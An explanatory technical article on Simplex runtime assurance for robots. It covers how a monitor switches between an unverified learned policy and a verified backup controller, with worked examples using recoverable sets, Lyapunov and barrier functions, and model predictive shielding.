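# Simplex-style runtime assurance for robots: switching control between a learned policy and a verified backup controller

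## The two controllers, the monitor and what each must do

Runtime assurance means checking a machine's behaviour while it operates and intervening before it breaks a safety rule. The Simplex architecture, a well-known form of it, uses two controllers and a monitor. The first controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The second is simple, often slow, and verified, meaning that engineers have proved it keeps the machine safe in every situation their model covers. The monitor watches the machine and decides, many times a second, which controller's commands reach the motors.

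Lui Sha, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for factories and defence systems. In robots today, the high-performance controller is often a neural network, which engineers can test at length but can rarely verify. *Safe Controller Synthesis using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes pairing an AI-enabled primary controller with a safety-focused backup as common in modern computer-controlled machines. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), Hobbs, Mote and colleagues see runtime assurance becoming the dominant way to enforce safety in real autonomous systems.

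### The control loop

A robot's controller works in a loop. At the start of each decision period, a fixed interval that may last a tenth of a second, it receives the robot's state, meaning the numbers needed to predict the robot's motion, such as position, heading, speed and the distances to nearby objects. It uses the state to compute a command, such as an acceleration, which the motors carry out until the next period begins. If s is the state and a is the command, a function f can model the physics, so that f(s, a) is the state one period later. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real machine deviates significantly from that model. One remedy is to let f return a set of possible next states, wide enough to contain the true one.

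In a Simplex design, the learned policy, an unverified neural network, proposes a command in every control period. The backup controller can compute its own command from the same state. The monitor uses a takeover condition to decide when control must pass to the backup, and a separate return condition to decide when the learned policy may resume control.

### Safe states and recoverable states

Designers first write down a safety requirement, such as staying at least 0.2 m from every obstacle. The states that satisfy it form the safe set. A moving robot can be in the safe set now and still be bound to leave it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will.

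The monitor therefore needs a smaller set. The recoverable set contains the states from which the backup controller is guaranteed to keep the robot in the safe set from then on. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R with two properties: R contains no unsafe state, and if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too, where β(s) is the command that the backup computes in state s. The backup thus never steps out of R, and a robot that it drives from inside R stays safe indefinitely. (Names differ across the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the first set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for states that will stay safe under a given controller.)

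A rover simulated by Phan and colleagues illustrates the difference. It is a disc of 0.1 m radius that drives to a target through a field of fixed round obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s, it can brake at 1.6 m/s², and its decision period is 0.1 s. It must keep a clearance of at least 0.2 m. Thirty-two distance sensors are spaced evenly around its rim. Each measures along a single line, so part of an obstacle can protrude undetected between two neighbouring lines. Phan and colleagues assume that it protrudes by at most 0.01 m and add that amount to the required distance. When the backup takes over, it first brakes as hard as possible until the rover stops.

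The recoverable set follows from school physics. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops, which for this rover is v²/3.2 metres. At the end of that distance it must still have 0.2 m of clearance, plus the 0.01 m allowance. The rover is therefore recoverable if

distance to the nearest obstacle ≥ 0.21 + v²/3.2 metres.

| Speed (m/s) | Braking distance (m) | Smallest recoverable distance (m) |
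|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.223 |
| 0.4 | 0.050 | 0.260 |
| 0.6 | 0.113 | 0.323 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.410 |

Suppose the rover is driving straight at a long wall at 0.8 m/s and is 0.30 m away. It is in the safe set, with 0.1 m to spare. Even if it brakes fully now, it needs 0.2 m to stop, so it will come to rest 0.1 m from the wall. It will break the clearance rule after about 0.15 s, while still moving at 0.57 m/s. No controller could prevent this, because the motors can do no more than brake directly away from the wall. The violation is therefore unavoidable even though the rover is still in the safe set.

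If the obstacle were a thin post, a controller that swerved might get past it, but the rover's backup brakes in a straight line, so the state would still lie outside that backup's recoverable set. Which states are recoverable therefore depends on the backup as well as the robot. The outer limit is the largest set of states that any permissible controller could keep safe, which Hobbs and colleagues call the viability kernel. A backup that recovers from fewer states than that leaves the learned policy a smaller set of states to operate in.

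The rover's formula is also conservative because it uses the shortest of the 32 sensor readings, whatever its direction. A rover driving at full speed parallel to a wall 0.35 m away therefore fails the test, even though braking would not bring it any closer to the wall. In a passage with 0.3 m of room on each side, the inequality holds only up to about 0.54 m/s. Phan and colleagues accept some lost speed in exchange for a test that needs only the shortest reading, the rover's speed and a line of arithmetic. They also assume that obstacles stand still, so a stationary rover with 0.21 m of room stays safe forever under their model, but the assumption fails if a person walks up to it.

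### What the monitor does in each period

The monitor must act before the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) explains that, because of inertia, it may be too late to correct anything by the time the next state is unsafe. Checking that the present state is recoverable is also not enough. At top speed the rover covers 0.08 m in a period. If it is 0.45 m from a wall, it passes this check, but after one more period at full speed it is 0.37 m away and fails.

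The monitor evaluates each command by the state it would lead to. In the rover, it simulates one period under the learned policy's proposed acceleration and checks whether the resulting state satisfies the inequality. If it does, the command goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise, the monitor discards the command and sends the backup's instead. The takeover condition must hold whenever the resulting state f(s, a) lies outside the recoverable set. It may also hold at other times, since an unnecessary takeover reduces performance but not safety.

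Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could be correct and still reject every command from the high-performance controller. A design therefore also needs what they call transparency, meaning that a well-behaved controller keeps control. A good monitor intervenes as late as it safely can, and much of the engineering effort goes into finding that point.

Simplex switching replaces the learned policy's whole command, whereas other safety filters modify it. In what Hobbs and colleagues call active set invariance filtering, an optimisation program runs in each period to find the command closest to the learned policy's among those that keep the robot in a set where some safe command always remains. Blending is an intermediate approach that mixes both controllers' commands as the robot nears the boundary, which makes interventions less abrupt. Optimising filters give smoother motion than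 switching, but they need derivatives of the robot's model and usually more computation, while a switch needs only a yes-or-no decision.

### What needs proof and what does not

The safety argument is that the robot starts in a recoverable state, the monitor passes on only commands that keep it in one, and the backup keeps it in one whenever it is in control. The learned policy only proposes commands, so the argument holds even if the policy is badly trained or an attacker has tampered with it. Designers must verify the backup and the monitor, both of which they can keep small. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) bases its design on this premise and treats the neural network as untrustworthy by definition.

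Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), illustrates the principle with sorting. Programmers can use a fast sorting program they have failed to verify if they also have a slow, verified one. Verified code stops the fast program from adding, deleting or changing any item, checks that its output is in order, and sets a timer. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct and usually fast, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program. Checking a robot's command is harder, because often no test can establish whether the command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller can handle the state after the command. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to a state the simple controller can't handle, and accepts all others.

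The US Air Force's F-16 fighter already uses such a scheme, with the human pilot as the unverified controller. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system predicts its own recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with the terrain, so its designers did not need to model how pilots behave. Hobbs and colleagues recount that in May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

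Engineers can retrain or replace a learned policy without repeating the safety proof, and a larger network does not make the proof harder. But engineers must trust more than the backup and the monitor. Sha adds that faults in the complex component must not corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one must run on time. Nesti and colleagues meet these requirements by dividing a single chip into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network on Linux, and the other runs sensing, motor control, the monitor and the backup. If the network's command is late, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the backup. Safety also depends on the sensors and the model f. The rover's proof assumes that both controllers know the full state, so it no longer holds if a distance sensor reads 0.5 m when the wall is 0.3 m away, even if the software has no errors.

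Safety in this sense also doesn't guarantee that the robot completes its task. A rover with a very poor learned policy keeps its clearance but spends most of its time braking. Hobbs and colleagues therefore present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, and they still want some evidence that the primary controller is sound.

### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex was originally meant to make old control software safer to upgrade. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a factory where researchers had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production completely. The usual protection was to run the same program on several computers and have them vote on the output, but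 this didn't help with upgrades. If a minority of the computers receives the new program, the others outvote it and nothing improves. If a majority receives it and it has a bug, the system fails.

Simplex lets the two controllers give different commands as long as both satisfy the requirements. This allowed a new controller to go into service while the plant ran, with a trusted "safety unit" beside it. Its developers demonstrated the method on an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged on a moving base that falls without constant correction, and invited the audience to insert bugs into the control program as it ran. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a semiconductor process that deposits thin films from a plasma.

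Sha's article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001) turned the technique into a general principle. Crenshaw's dissertation, *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), which Sha supervised, describes the principle as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The article also makes an economic argument, which Foo's slides of the same title reproduce. Let a program's reliability over a fixed time be e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E the effort spent on it, in suitable units. With C = 1 and E = 10, one program works with probability 0.90. If the same effort is split equally among three independent versions that vote, each works with probability 0.74 and the majority is right with probability 0.83, which is worse than the single program. A core with a tenth of the complexity reaches 0.90 with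 a tenth of the effort. The formula is a toy, but it explains why the backup should be simple and why a second sophisticated controller would be a poor substitute. The article already listed neural networks among the hard-to-verify controllers that belong on the high-performance side.

Phan and colleagues note that in the early designs, a controller that had produced an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. That makes sense in a factory, where an engineer will want to examine the faulty upgrade before it runs again. But a rover halfway to its target has no engineer nearby, so a single bad command from the learned policy would leave the backup in charge for the rest of the trip. Phan and colleagues therefore gave their monitor a condition for returning control to the learned policy.

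## Choosing a backup, computing what it can recover, and setting the takeover condition

Engineers choose the backup controller first, because the recoverable set and the takeover condition both depend on it. The backup must bring the robot into a situation it can maintain indefinitely. A ground vehicle or a helicopter can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup steers it onto a loiter circle. Hobbs and colleagues give a spacecraft the option of an elliptical orbit around its neighbour that never comes closer than a set minimum distance.

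### What each backup costs in recoverable states

When a long wall is straight ahead, full braking needs less room than any other manoeuvre. A vehicle that turns at constant speed v with the same acceleration a moves v²/a towards the wall, the radius of the turn, which is twice its braking distance. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover simulated by Phan and colleagues would need 0.2 m to brake and 0.4 m to turn. Softer braking also needs more room. If the backup braked at 0.8 m/s² instead of 1.6 m/s² to protect a fragile load, the rover would need 0.61 m of room at top speed instead of 0.41 m, and the learned policy could no longer drive at that speed between those two distances from the wall.

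A backup that only brakes leaves the robot standing in front of the obstacle, so the rover's backup has a second phase. Once the rover has stopped, the backup randomly picks a heading that the sensors show to be safe, rotates the rover and drives that way. It checks the takeover condition after every period and returns to braking if the condition holds. The second phase doesn't reduce the set of recoverable states, because the rover can still brake to a stop from every state it passes through.

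A multirotor drone can brake to a hover by tilting. At a tilt of 30 degrees it decelerates at about 5.7 m/s², so stopping from 10 m/s takes almost 9 m, plus the distance it covers while it tilts. Hovering also uses up the battery. Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in their spacecraft's state and require that it never run out. If a drone designer treats battery charge the same way, no hover is safe forever, and the backup must end in a landing. Positions over water or a crowd are then in the recoverable set only if the drone has enough charge to reach clear ground.

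A backup that returns the robot to its path, or retreats to a known place such as a charging dock, leaves it where it can resume its task. But the manoeuvre takes longer than a stop and must stay safe throughout. Hobbs and colleagues warn that forecasts of longer recovery manoeuvres may be more sensitive to noise.

In some machines the backup can do very little. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, a pump that delivers insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. No controller can remove insulin once it has been delivered, so the backup turns off the pump. The recoverable states are those from which the patient's blood glucose, with the pump off, never falls below 4 mmol/L. After a large overdose the patient is outside that set, and a more sophisticated backup would not help.

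### A recoverable set from a Lyapunov function

One line of basic physics was enough to compute the rover's recoverable set. Computing it for a backup that steers the robot back to a target requires a more general method. The oldest uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases along every path the robot takes under the backup.

For example, a cart moves along a straight track that ends 1 m to either side of the middle. Its state is its position x, measured from the middle, and its velocity v. The motor supplies an acceleration u of at most 2 m/s² in either direction. Because u is the rate of change of v, and v is the rate of change of x, engineers call this system a double integrator. The backup controller applies u = −(x + 2v), which pulls the cart towards the middle and damps its motion.

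Under this backup, the state z = (x, v) changes at the rate Az, where the matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, −2). The designer looks for a function V = zᵀPz that falls at the rate x² + v². This requires AᵀP + PA = −I, where I is the identity matrix, and the equation has one solution: P has the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5). Written out,

V = 1.5x² + xv + 0.5v².

V is positive everywhere except when the cart is at rest in the middle, and it always falls until the cart gets there. A cart that starts with V ≤ c therefore never leaves the region V ≤ c, which is an ellipse in the plane of position and velocity. We still need to find the largest c for which the whole ellipse lies within the limits.

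Rewriting the function as V = x² + ½(x + v)² makes the track limit easy to check. The second term cannot be negative, so V ≤ c implies x² ≤ c. The limit |x| ≤ 1 therefore allows c = 1.

The motor limit is stricter. Let q = (x + v)/√2. Then V = x² + q², and the size of the command is |x + 2v| = |2√2·q − x|. On the circle V = c, its largest value is √(8 + 1)·√c = 3√c. The limit |u| ≤ 2 requires 3√c ≤ 2, so c can be at most 4/9, and the guarantee covers positions only up to 0.67 m from the middle. A designer who checked only the track limit would certify an ellipse with more than twice the area, and in parts of it the motor could not deliver the commands the proof relies on.

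The smaller ellipse is safe but conservative. The backup can recover from anywhere in the ellipse V ≤ 1, even though the motor sometimes saturates at 2 m/s² outside the smaller ellipse and the calculation above doesn't apply when it does. Write s for x + v. Where the motor saturates at −2, V changes at the rate s(s + x − 2) − 2x². Inside the ellipse V ≤ 1, s + x never exceeds √3, and s is positive wherever the motor saturates in this direction, so V still falls. By symmetry, the same holds in the other direction. This extra proof takes a few lines for one motor and two state variables, but it gets much harder for a robot with a dozen motors and a dozen state variables.

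This method goes back to the early work on Simplex. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues describe it as efficient but limited to machines with linear dynamics and a linear backup controller.

### Barrier functions and offline reachability

An ellipse is a poor fit for many recoverable sets. A cart standing still 0.9 m from the middle is outside both ellipses above, although the backup would simply pull it back with a command of 0.9 m/s². Barrier functions allow other shapes. A barrier function h is negative in every unsafe state, and under the backup it must satisfy

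rate of change of h ≥ −σ(h),

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. While h is large it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only ever more slowly, so it never gets below zero, and every state with h > 0 is recoverable. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h need not fall towards a resting point. Yang and colleagues apply barriers to a water tank whose level keeps rising and draining as a pump and a valve switch on and off. The level never settles, which rules out a Lyapunov argument, and an aircraft on a loiter circle presents the same difficulty.

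For the cart, the backup u = −(x + 2v) also keeps the state inside the six-sided region |x| ≤ 1, |x + v| ≤ 1, |x + 2v| ≤ 2. On the edge x = 1, the velocity cannot be positive, because x + v is at most 1. On the edge x + v = 1, that sum falls at a rate of 1 per second. On the edge x + 2v = 2, the sum x + 2v falls at a rate of at least 2.5 per second. By symmetry, the state cannot cross any of the six edges. The motor never saturates inside the region, because |x + 2v| ≤ 2 is the motor limit. The cart standing at 0.9 m is now inside the region.

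| Region in the plane of x and v | Controller | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse V ≤ 4/9 | u = −(x + 2v), motor never saturates | 1.97 |
| Six-sided region | u = −(x + 2v), motor never saturates | 3.50 |
| Ellipse V ≤ 1 | u = −(x + 2v), cut off at ±2 | 4.44 |
| All states from which the cart can stop on the track | full braking, then standing still | 7.54 |

The last row is also the largest region that any controller could achieve with this motor. The backup that returns the cart to the middle, with its simplest proof, excludes about three-quarters of the states from which braking would save the cart. A better proof can recover only part of that loss, because the rest comes from the backup itself.

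Barrier functions are hard to find. One method, sum-of-squares optimisation, searches for a polynomial h for which every expression that must be non-negative can be written as a sum of squared polynomials. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, start from an ellipse given by a Lyapunov function and let the optimiser expand it step by step into other shapes. The method needs polynomial dynamics, although a change of coordinates can sometimes convert other equations exactly to polynomial form. Yang and colleagues add that the solver can return a wrong answer because of numerical problems. They pass each result to the logic solver Z3, which searches for a state that violates one of the inequalities. If it finds one, they change the parameters and start again.

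Damare and colleagues also tried a neural network as the barrier. They train a small network on sampled states, then use an optimiser to search for a state where the network violates the barrier's defining conditions. They use each such state to guide further training until the search proves that none remain. The monitor can use this network because, unlike the learned policy, it is small enough to verify completely.

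Offline reachability analysis computes, region by region, where the robot can go under the backup, and keeps the states from which the robot never reaches an unsafe one, so nobody has to search for a function. It works for nonlinear robots and for robots that switch between modes of operation, but Yang and colleagues list three drawbacks. First, the number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per variable, the cart needs 10,000 cells, while a drone with three positions and three velocities needs a trillion. Second, the algorithms overestimate what the robot can reach, and the excess tends to grow with the time horizon. The robot must be able to stay safe indefinitely from a recoverable state, so the estimate may grow without bound, or settle at one so loose that the analysis rejects many recoverable states. Third, tuning the algorithm's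 parameters takes expertise and repeated trials.

Yang and colleagues therefore compute a barrier function in advance to describe the recoverable set, and use reachability analysis to predict only one decision period ahead, so errors have little time to build up.

### From a recoverable set to a takeover condition

The monitor must determine whether the robot will still be recoverable at the next decision, and Phan and colleagues list three ways to do this. The monitor can shrink the recoverable set by the most that the state can change in one decision period, and switch to the backup when the robot leaves the smaller set. It can simulate the proposed command for one period, as the rover's monitor does. Or it can compute all states reachable within one period and check whether any lies outside the recoverable set.

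With no look-ahead, the rover moving at 0.5 m/s is in a recoverable state if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.21 + 0.5²/3.2 = 0.288 m away. If the policy then accelerates at the full 1.6 m/s² for one 0.1 s period, the rover covers 0.058 m and reaches 0.66 m/s, from which it needs 0.136 m to brake. To remain recoverable, it therefore has to start the period at least 0.21 + 0.058 + 0.136 = 0.404 m from the obstacle.

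| What the monitor assumes for the next period, at 0.5 m/s | Takeover distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Full braking | 0.288 |
| Constant speed | 0.338 |
| Full acceleration | 0.404 |
| Largest changes possible at any speed | 0.426 |

A monitor that simulates the proposed command uses whichever of the first three rows applies, or a value in between. A monitor that looks only at the state must always assume the worst command and use 0.404 m, so at 0.35 m from an obstacle it takes control even from a policy that is already braking. The last row is the cruder form of shrinking, which uses one fixed margin for all states and assumes that the rover moves 0.08 m and gains 0.16 m/s. The designer can calculate this margin once, but it is larger than necessary at low speeds, when the rover could not move that far.

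A test of the state alone is still useful because it does not depend on the policy's command arriving on time, and because in some systems nobody can know all the relevant commands. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) gives each robot in a group its own monitor and backup. The robots can sense each other's positions and velocities but do not exchange planned commands, so each monitor has to allow for the worst that its own robot and its neighbours could do. The monitor evaluates a barrier function for every pair of neighbours and switches to the backup if the value is less than the function's worst possible rate of decrease in the current state multiplied by the time between checks.

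That margin ignores changes in the rate during the period. For the rover, the natural barrier is h = d − 0.21 − v²/3.2, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. At 0.5 m/s and full acceleration, h falls at 1 m/s, so the margin for 0.1 s is 0.1 m and the takeover distance is 0.388 m. But h falls faster as the rover speeds up, so a rover that starts the period at 0.388 m ends it at h = −0.016 m, outside the recoverable set. A correct takeover condition has to cover this error too.

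The one-step reachable set is the most thorough of the three constructions, and it is needed when wind, slippery ground or an imprecise model makes the next state uncertain. Yang and colleagues compute two sets in each period from the measured state and the proposed command. One contains every state that the robot could pass through during the period, and none of these may be unsafe. The other contains the states it could be in when the period ends, and all of these must be recoverable. Both checks are necessary. A fast robot might clip the corner of an obstacle in mid-period and be clear of it by the next decision, so a test of the end state alone would miss the collision. (Some designs look two periods ahead rather than one.)

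The computation has to finish within the period. Yang and colleagues cite an online algorithm that has handled systems with up to 30 dimensions. For larger systems, they suggest dividing the states and commands into regions, computing each region's reachable set in advance, and looking up the right one while the robot moves. A table that covers only states is more conservative, for the same reason as any state-only test.

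### Barrier-based Simplex

Barrier-based Simplex, the method of Damare and colleagues, replaces the reachability computation with a formula. The monitor knows the barrier h, the state s, the proposed command a and the model of the machine. From these it can calculate how fast h is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and so on. A Taylor expansion combines these rates into a forecast of h at the end of a period of length η:

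ĥ(s, a) = h(s) + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The forecast stops after n terms, so it has an error. Taylor's theorem bounds this error by

λ(a) = the largest value of |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|·ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!

over all admissible states, which are the states within fixed upper and lower limits on each variable. The barrier at the end of the period is therefore at least ĥ − λ. This holds only if the state stays within the limits for the whole period. To make sure of that, Damare and colleagues move each limit inwards by the most that the variable can change in one period under the command a. The monitor takes over if

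ĥ(s, a) − λ(a) ≤ 0, or s lies outside the tightened limits.

One term is enough for the rover's barrier. The forecast is d − 0.288 − 0.1, the second rate of change is −3.2 m/s² under full acceleration, and the error bound is 3.2 × 0.1²/2 = 0.016 m. The monitor takes over at 0.388 + 0.016 = 0.404 m, the same distance that simulation gave. The method is hardly necessary here, because the rover's motion over one period has a simple exact solution. The method is useful when the equations have no such solution and a full reachability computation would take too long.

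The proof has a gap. The formula forecasts the barrier's value at the end of the period, but Damare and colleagues also treat that forecast as a lower bound throughout the period. A barrier that dipped below zero and recovered within one period would therefore pass the test. Checking the polynomial's minimum over the whole period would fix this. Such a dip is unlikely in their case study because the period is very short.

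That case study is a microgrid, a small network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The learned policy is a neural network that controls the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, and the backup is a droop controller, a standard simple regulator. The voltage must stay within 3% of 0.48 kV, and the monitor decides every 3.2 milliseconds whether to switch controllers. Damare and colleagues tested three configurations, with barrier polynomials of 41, 67 and 92 terms. They solve the optimisation problems for the error bound and the tightened limits at design time, so the monitor only evaluates formulas during operation.

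To find out whether the monitor intervenes too early, they replaced the policy with a dummy that keeps raising the voltage. The upper limit was 0.4944 kV. Averaged over 100 runs, the monitor took over at 0.4921 kV, after 127.4 periods. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods, about 9 milliseconds later. The policy could therefore use about 84% of the permitted rise in voltage. The remaining 16% or so overstates the waste, because the backup has to take over some time before a violation to prevent it. In a shorter version of the paper, Damare and colleagues repeat the test with the neural barrier, which let the voltage rise slightly further before taking over, to 0.4923 kV after 128.1 periods.

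In the simplest configuration, the trained policy brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup. The monitor never intervened in the 100 runs of each configuration. Damare and colleagues then searched for states in which the policy fails, using an attack algorithm that started from 100,000 states. It found five states from which the policy alone broke the voltage limit. With the monitor and backup in place, none of the five led to a violation.

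The proof assumes an exact model, but Damare and colleagues derived the barrier from a simplified model and ran the experiments on a detailed real-time simulator of power systems. The voltages in the two differed by 0.04% to 0.12% on average, depending on the configuration, and by at most 0.21%. The takeover margin of 0.46% is about twice that maximum, which may explain why the guarantee held despite the mismatch. A later journal version, *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, extends the method to approximate models and to machines that switch between modes.

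One-period tests of this kind take very little computing time, but they cannot make up for a small recoverable set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that the guarantees of conditions derived from barrier functions are only as accurate as the underlying certificate, and that these conditions become conservative when the certificate is restrictive. The paper instead constructs safe regions of attraction while the machine is running.

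### Several backups with a deadline

Using more than one backup can enlarge the recoverable set. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* computes a family of backups, each running at a different rate. In its design, the learned policy works in a preferred region inside the safe set, and after a takeover the backup must return the machine to that region within a given time.

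The deadline determines how fast the Lyapunov function must fall. If r is the shortest distance from the target state to the edge of the preferred region, R the longest distance to the edge of the safe set, and k the number of periods before the deadline, V must shrink in each period by at least the fraction

1 − (r/R)^(2/k).

Suppose R is four times r and the deadline is 2 seconds. A backup that runs every 20 milliseconds has 100 periods and must reduce V by 2.7% in each. One that runs every 200 milliseconds has ten periods and must reduce V by 24% in each. Running the backup less often saves computing time, but at some slow rates no solution exists.

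For each rate, an optimiser looks for a linear backup that meets this requirement and for the largest ellipse V ≤ c inside the safe set. The function V − c serves as the barrier, so no separate search is needed. At runtime, the monitor considers only backups whose ellipse contains the current state and normally picks the one that reduces its own V fastest. The ellipses overlap, and together they cover more states than any single one.

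In simulations of aircraft pitch control, the optimiser found usable backups at five different rates for a 1-second deadline and at nine for a 2.5-second deadline. For an inverted pendulum, it found eight backups with a 2.5-second deadline and three with a 2-second deadline, but with a 1-second deadline the ellipses were too small to be useful. A tighter deadline thus shrinks the recoverable set, as gentler braking does. In one pendulum run, the state lay outside the ellipse of the backup that runs every 80 milliseconds but inside the ellipse of one that runs every 160 milliseconds. The monitor used the slower backup first, then switched to the faster one once the pendulum was closer to its target.

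The optimisation problem limits the states but not the commands, even though the command limit determined the size of the cart's region. The deadline formula also assumes that V measures plain distance. When the cart's V falls to one-sixteenth of its starting value, the state could still be at 60% of its original distance from the target, rather than the 25% the formula gives. A designer can correct for this by requiring V to decrease faster. The method also applies only to linearised models, so its guarantee weakens as the machine moves away from the point of linearisation.

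### Robots near their physical limits

All these methods are hard to apply to a racing car whose tyres are about to slide, because its models are least reliable where it performs best. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should certify only a recovery mode, without trying to prove anything about the controller that drives at the limit. That controller runs unmodified until the recovery mode takes over completely at a chosen moment. Filters that modify the controller's commands need a trustworthy model of the whole safe set, and they reduce performance by steering the robot away from the edge of that set.

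They acknowledge that this is the premise of Simplex, and their argument still relies on invariance, but only for the recovery mode. They add a certificate of how fast the recovery mode converges to its reference trajectory, such as a cautious line around the track. To get this rate, they compute a tube around the reference in which the recovery mode is contracting, meaning that any two trajectories under its control approach each other at a guaranteed exponential rate γ. The reference is itself such a trajectory, so a robot that switches to the recovery mode anywhere inside the tube converges to the reference. If L is the distance from the reference at the moment of the switch, in a suitable metric, the distance after t seconds is at most L·e^(−γt).

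In the simple case of the cart, with distance measured by √V from the middle of the track, the backup contracts at γ = 0.29 per second, so the distance halves in at most 2.4 seconds. The rate also determines how much disturbance the guarantee can tolerate. If a disturbance pushes the cart outwards at a speed w, measured in the same distance, the cart still cannot leave a tube of radius r as long as w is less than γr. A yes-or-no test of whether a state is recoverable gives no such margin. Berrueta and colleagues also require the recovery mode's commands to stay within the actuators' limits throughout the tube, the condition missing from the family of backups above.

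Their monitor forecasts the robot's behaviour in both modes, finds the interval in which the robot will still be inside the tube, and picks the best moment in that interval to switch. Every moment that satisfies the constraints is safe, so a poor choice by the optimiser only reduces performance. The forecast may be unreliable when the deployed controller is a learned policy, because the policy's behaviour over the next few seconds can be hard to predict. Checking whether the robot is in the tube now needs no forecast, but a monitor that checks periodically still needs a margin for what the policy might do before the next check.

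In simulated quadrotor flights past obstacles with uncertain positions, this method outperformed filters based on barrier functions, including one with a backup controller. Berrueta and colleagues also ran it on a full-scale autonomous racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip. Their proofs cover a single switch to the recovery mode but not the return to the deployed controller.

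## Checking the escape route while the robot is moving

A recoverable set computed in advance covers only the surroundings that its designers described. A delivery robot in a new street meets obstacles in positions nobody listed, and adding every obstacle's position to the state makes computing the set require far too much computation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) checks one state at a time instead of computing the whole set. In each decision period, the monitor simulates the backup controller from the state the robot is about to enter. If the simulated backup brings the robot to safety, that state is recoverable.

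### The validity test

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, write this check in a form that covers several methods. The monitor simulates a candidate trajectory, in which the robot follows the learned policy for a time T_S and then the backup for a time T_B. The candidate is valid if

- the robot stays in the safe set from the start until time T_S + T_B, and
- at time T_S + T_B it is in a terminal set, a part of the safe set that the robot never leaves while the backup drives.

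Simulating a few seconds is therefore enough to establish safety for all later time. The simulation covers the period up to T_S + T_B, and the terminal set covers the time after that. Designers still need an advance proof, but only for the terminal set, which can be small.

For the simulated rover described earlier, the terminal set could be all states in which the rover stands still with at least 0.21 m of clearance. Braking from top speed takes half a second, so T_B = 0.5 s. The rover driving parallel to a wall failed the check with the earlier formula but passes this one, because in the simulation it brakes without getting any closer to the wall. However, the monitor now needs the positions of the obstacles as well as the shortest distance to them, and a model that stays accurate for the whole simulated time.

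### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's method, model predictive shielding, uses the shortest possible T_S, one decision period. In state s, the monitor does the following:

1. It computes the learned policy's command and the state s′ to which that command leads.
2. It simulates the backup from s′ for up to N periods. If the robot enters the terminal set, s′ is recoverable. If the robot first leaves the safe set, or if the N periods run out, the monitor treats s′ as not recoverable.
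3. If s′ is recoverable, it sends the policy's command to the motors. Otherwise it sends the backup's command for s.

The backup is available in step 3 because the monitor let the robot enter s only after a simulated backup had succeeded from there. The computing time grows in proportion to N. If a simulation takes too long, the monitor can stop it and count s′ as not recoverable, which reduces performance but not safety.

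Bastani divides the backup into two parts. A recovery policy drives the robot towards a state where it can rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot, and an equilibrium policy then holds it there. Only the equilibrium policy needs a proof. The recovery policy can be a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, because the simulation catches its failures. For the equilibrium policy, Bastani uses a linear controller and finds the region where it can hold the robot with sum-of-squares optimisation, which Damare and colleagues use for barrier functions.

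Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole while moving right, with the pole's angle limited to 0.15 radians. He trained the learned policy on runs of 200 steps, and it was safe without a monitor on runs of that length. On runs of 1,000 steps it was almost never safe, while the shielded version stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was also safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region that the equilibrium policy can hold. The safety proof does not strictly apply to this experiment, because it assumes polynomial dynamics and Bastani replaced the cart's equations with a polynomial approximation.

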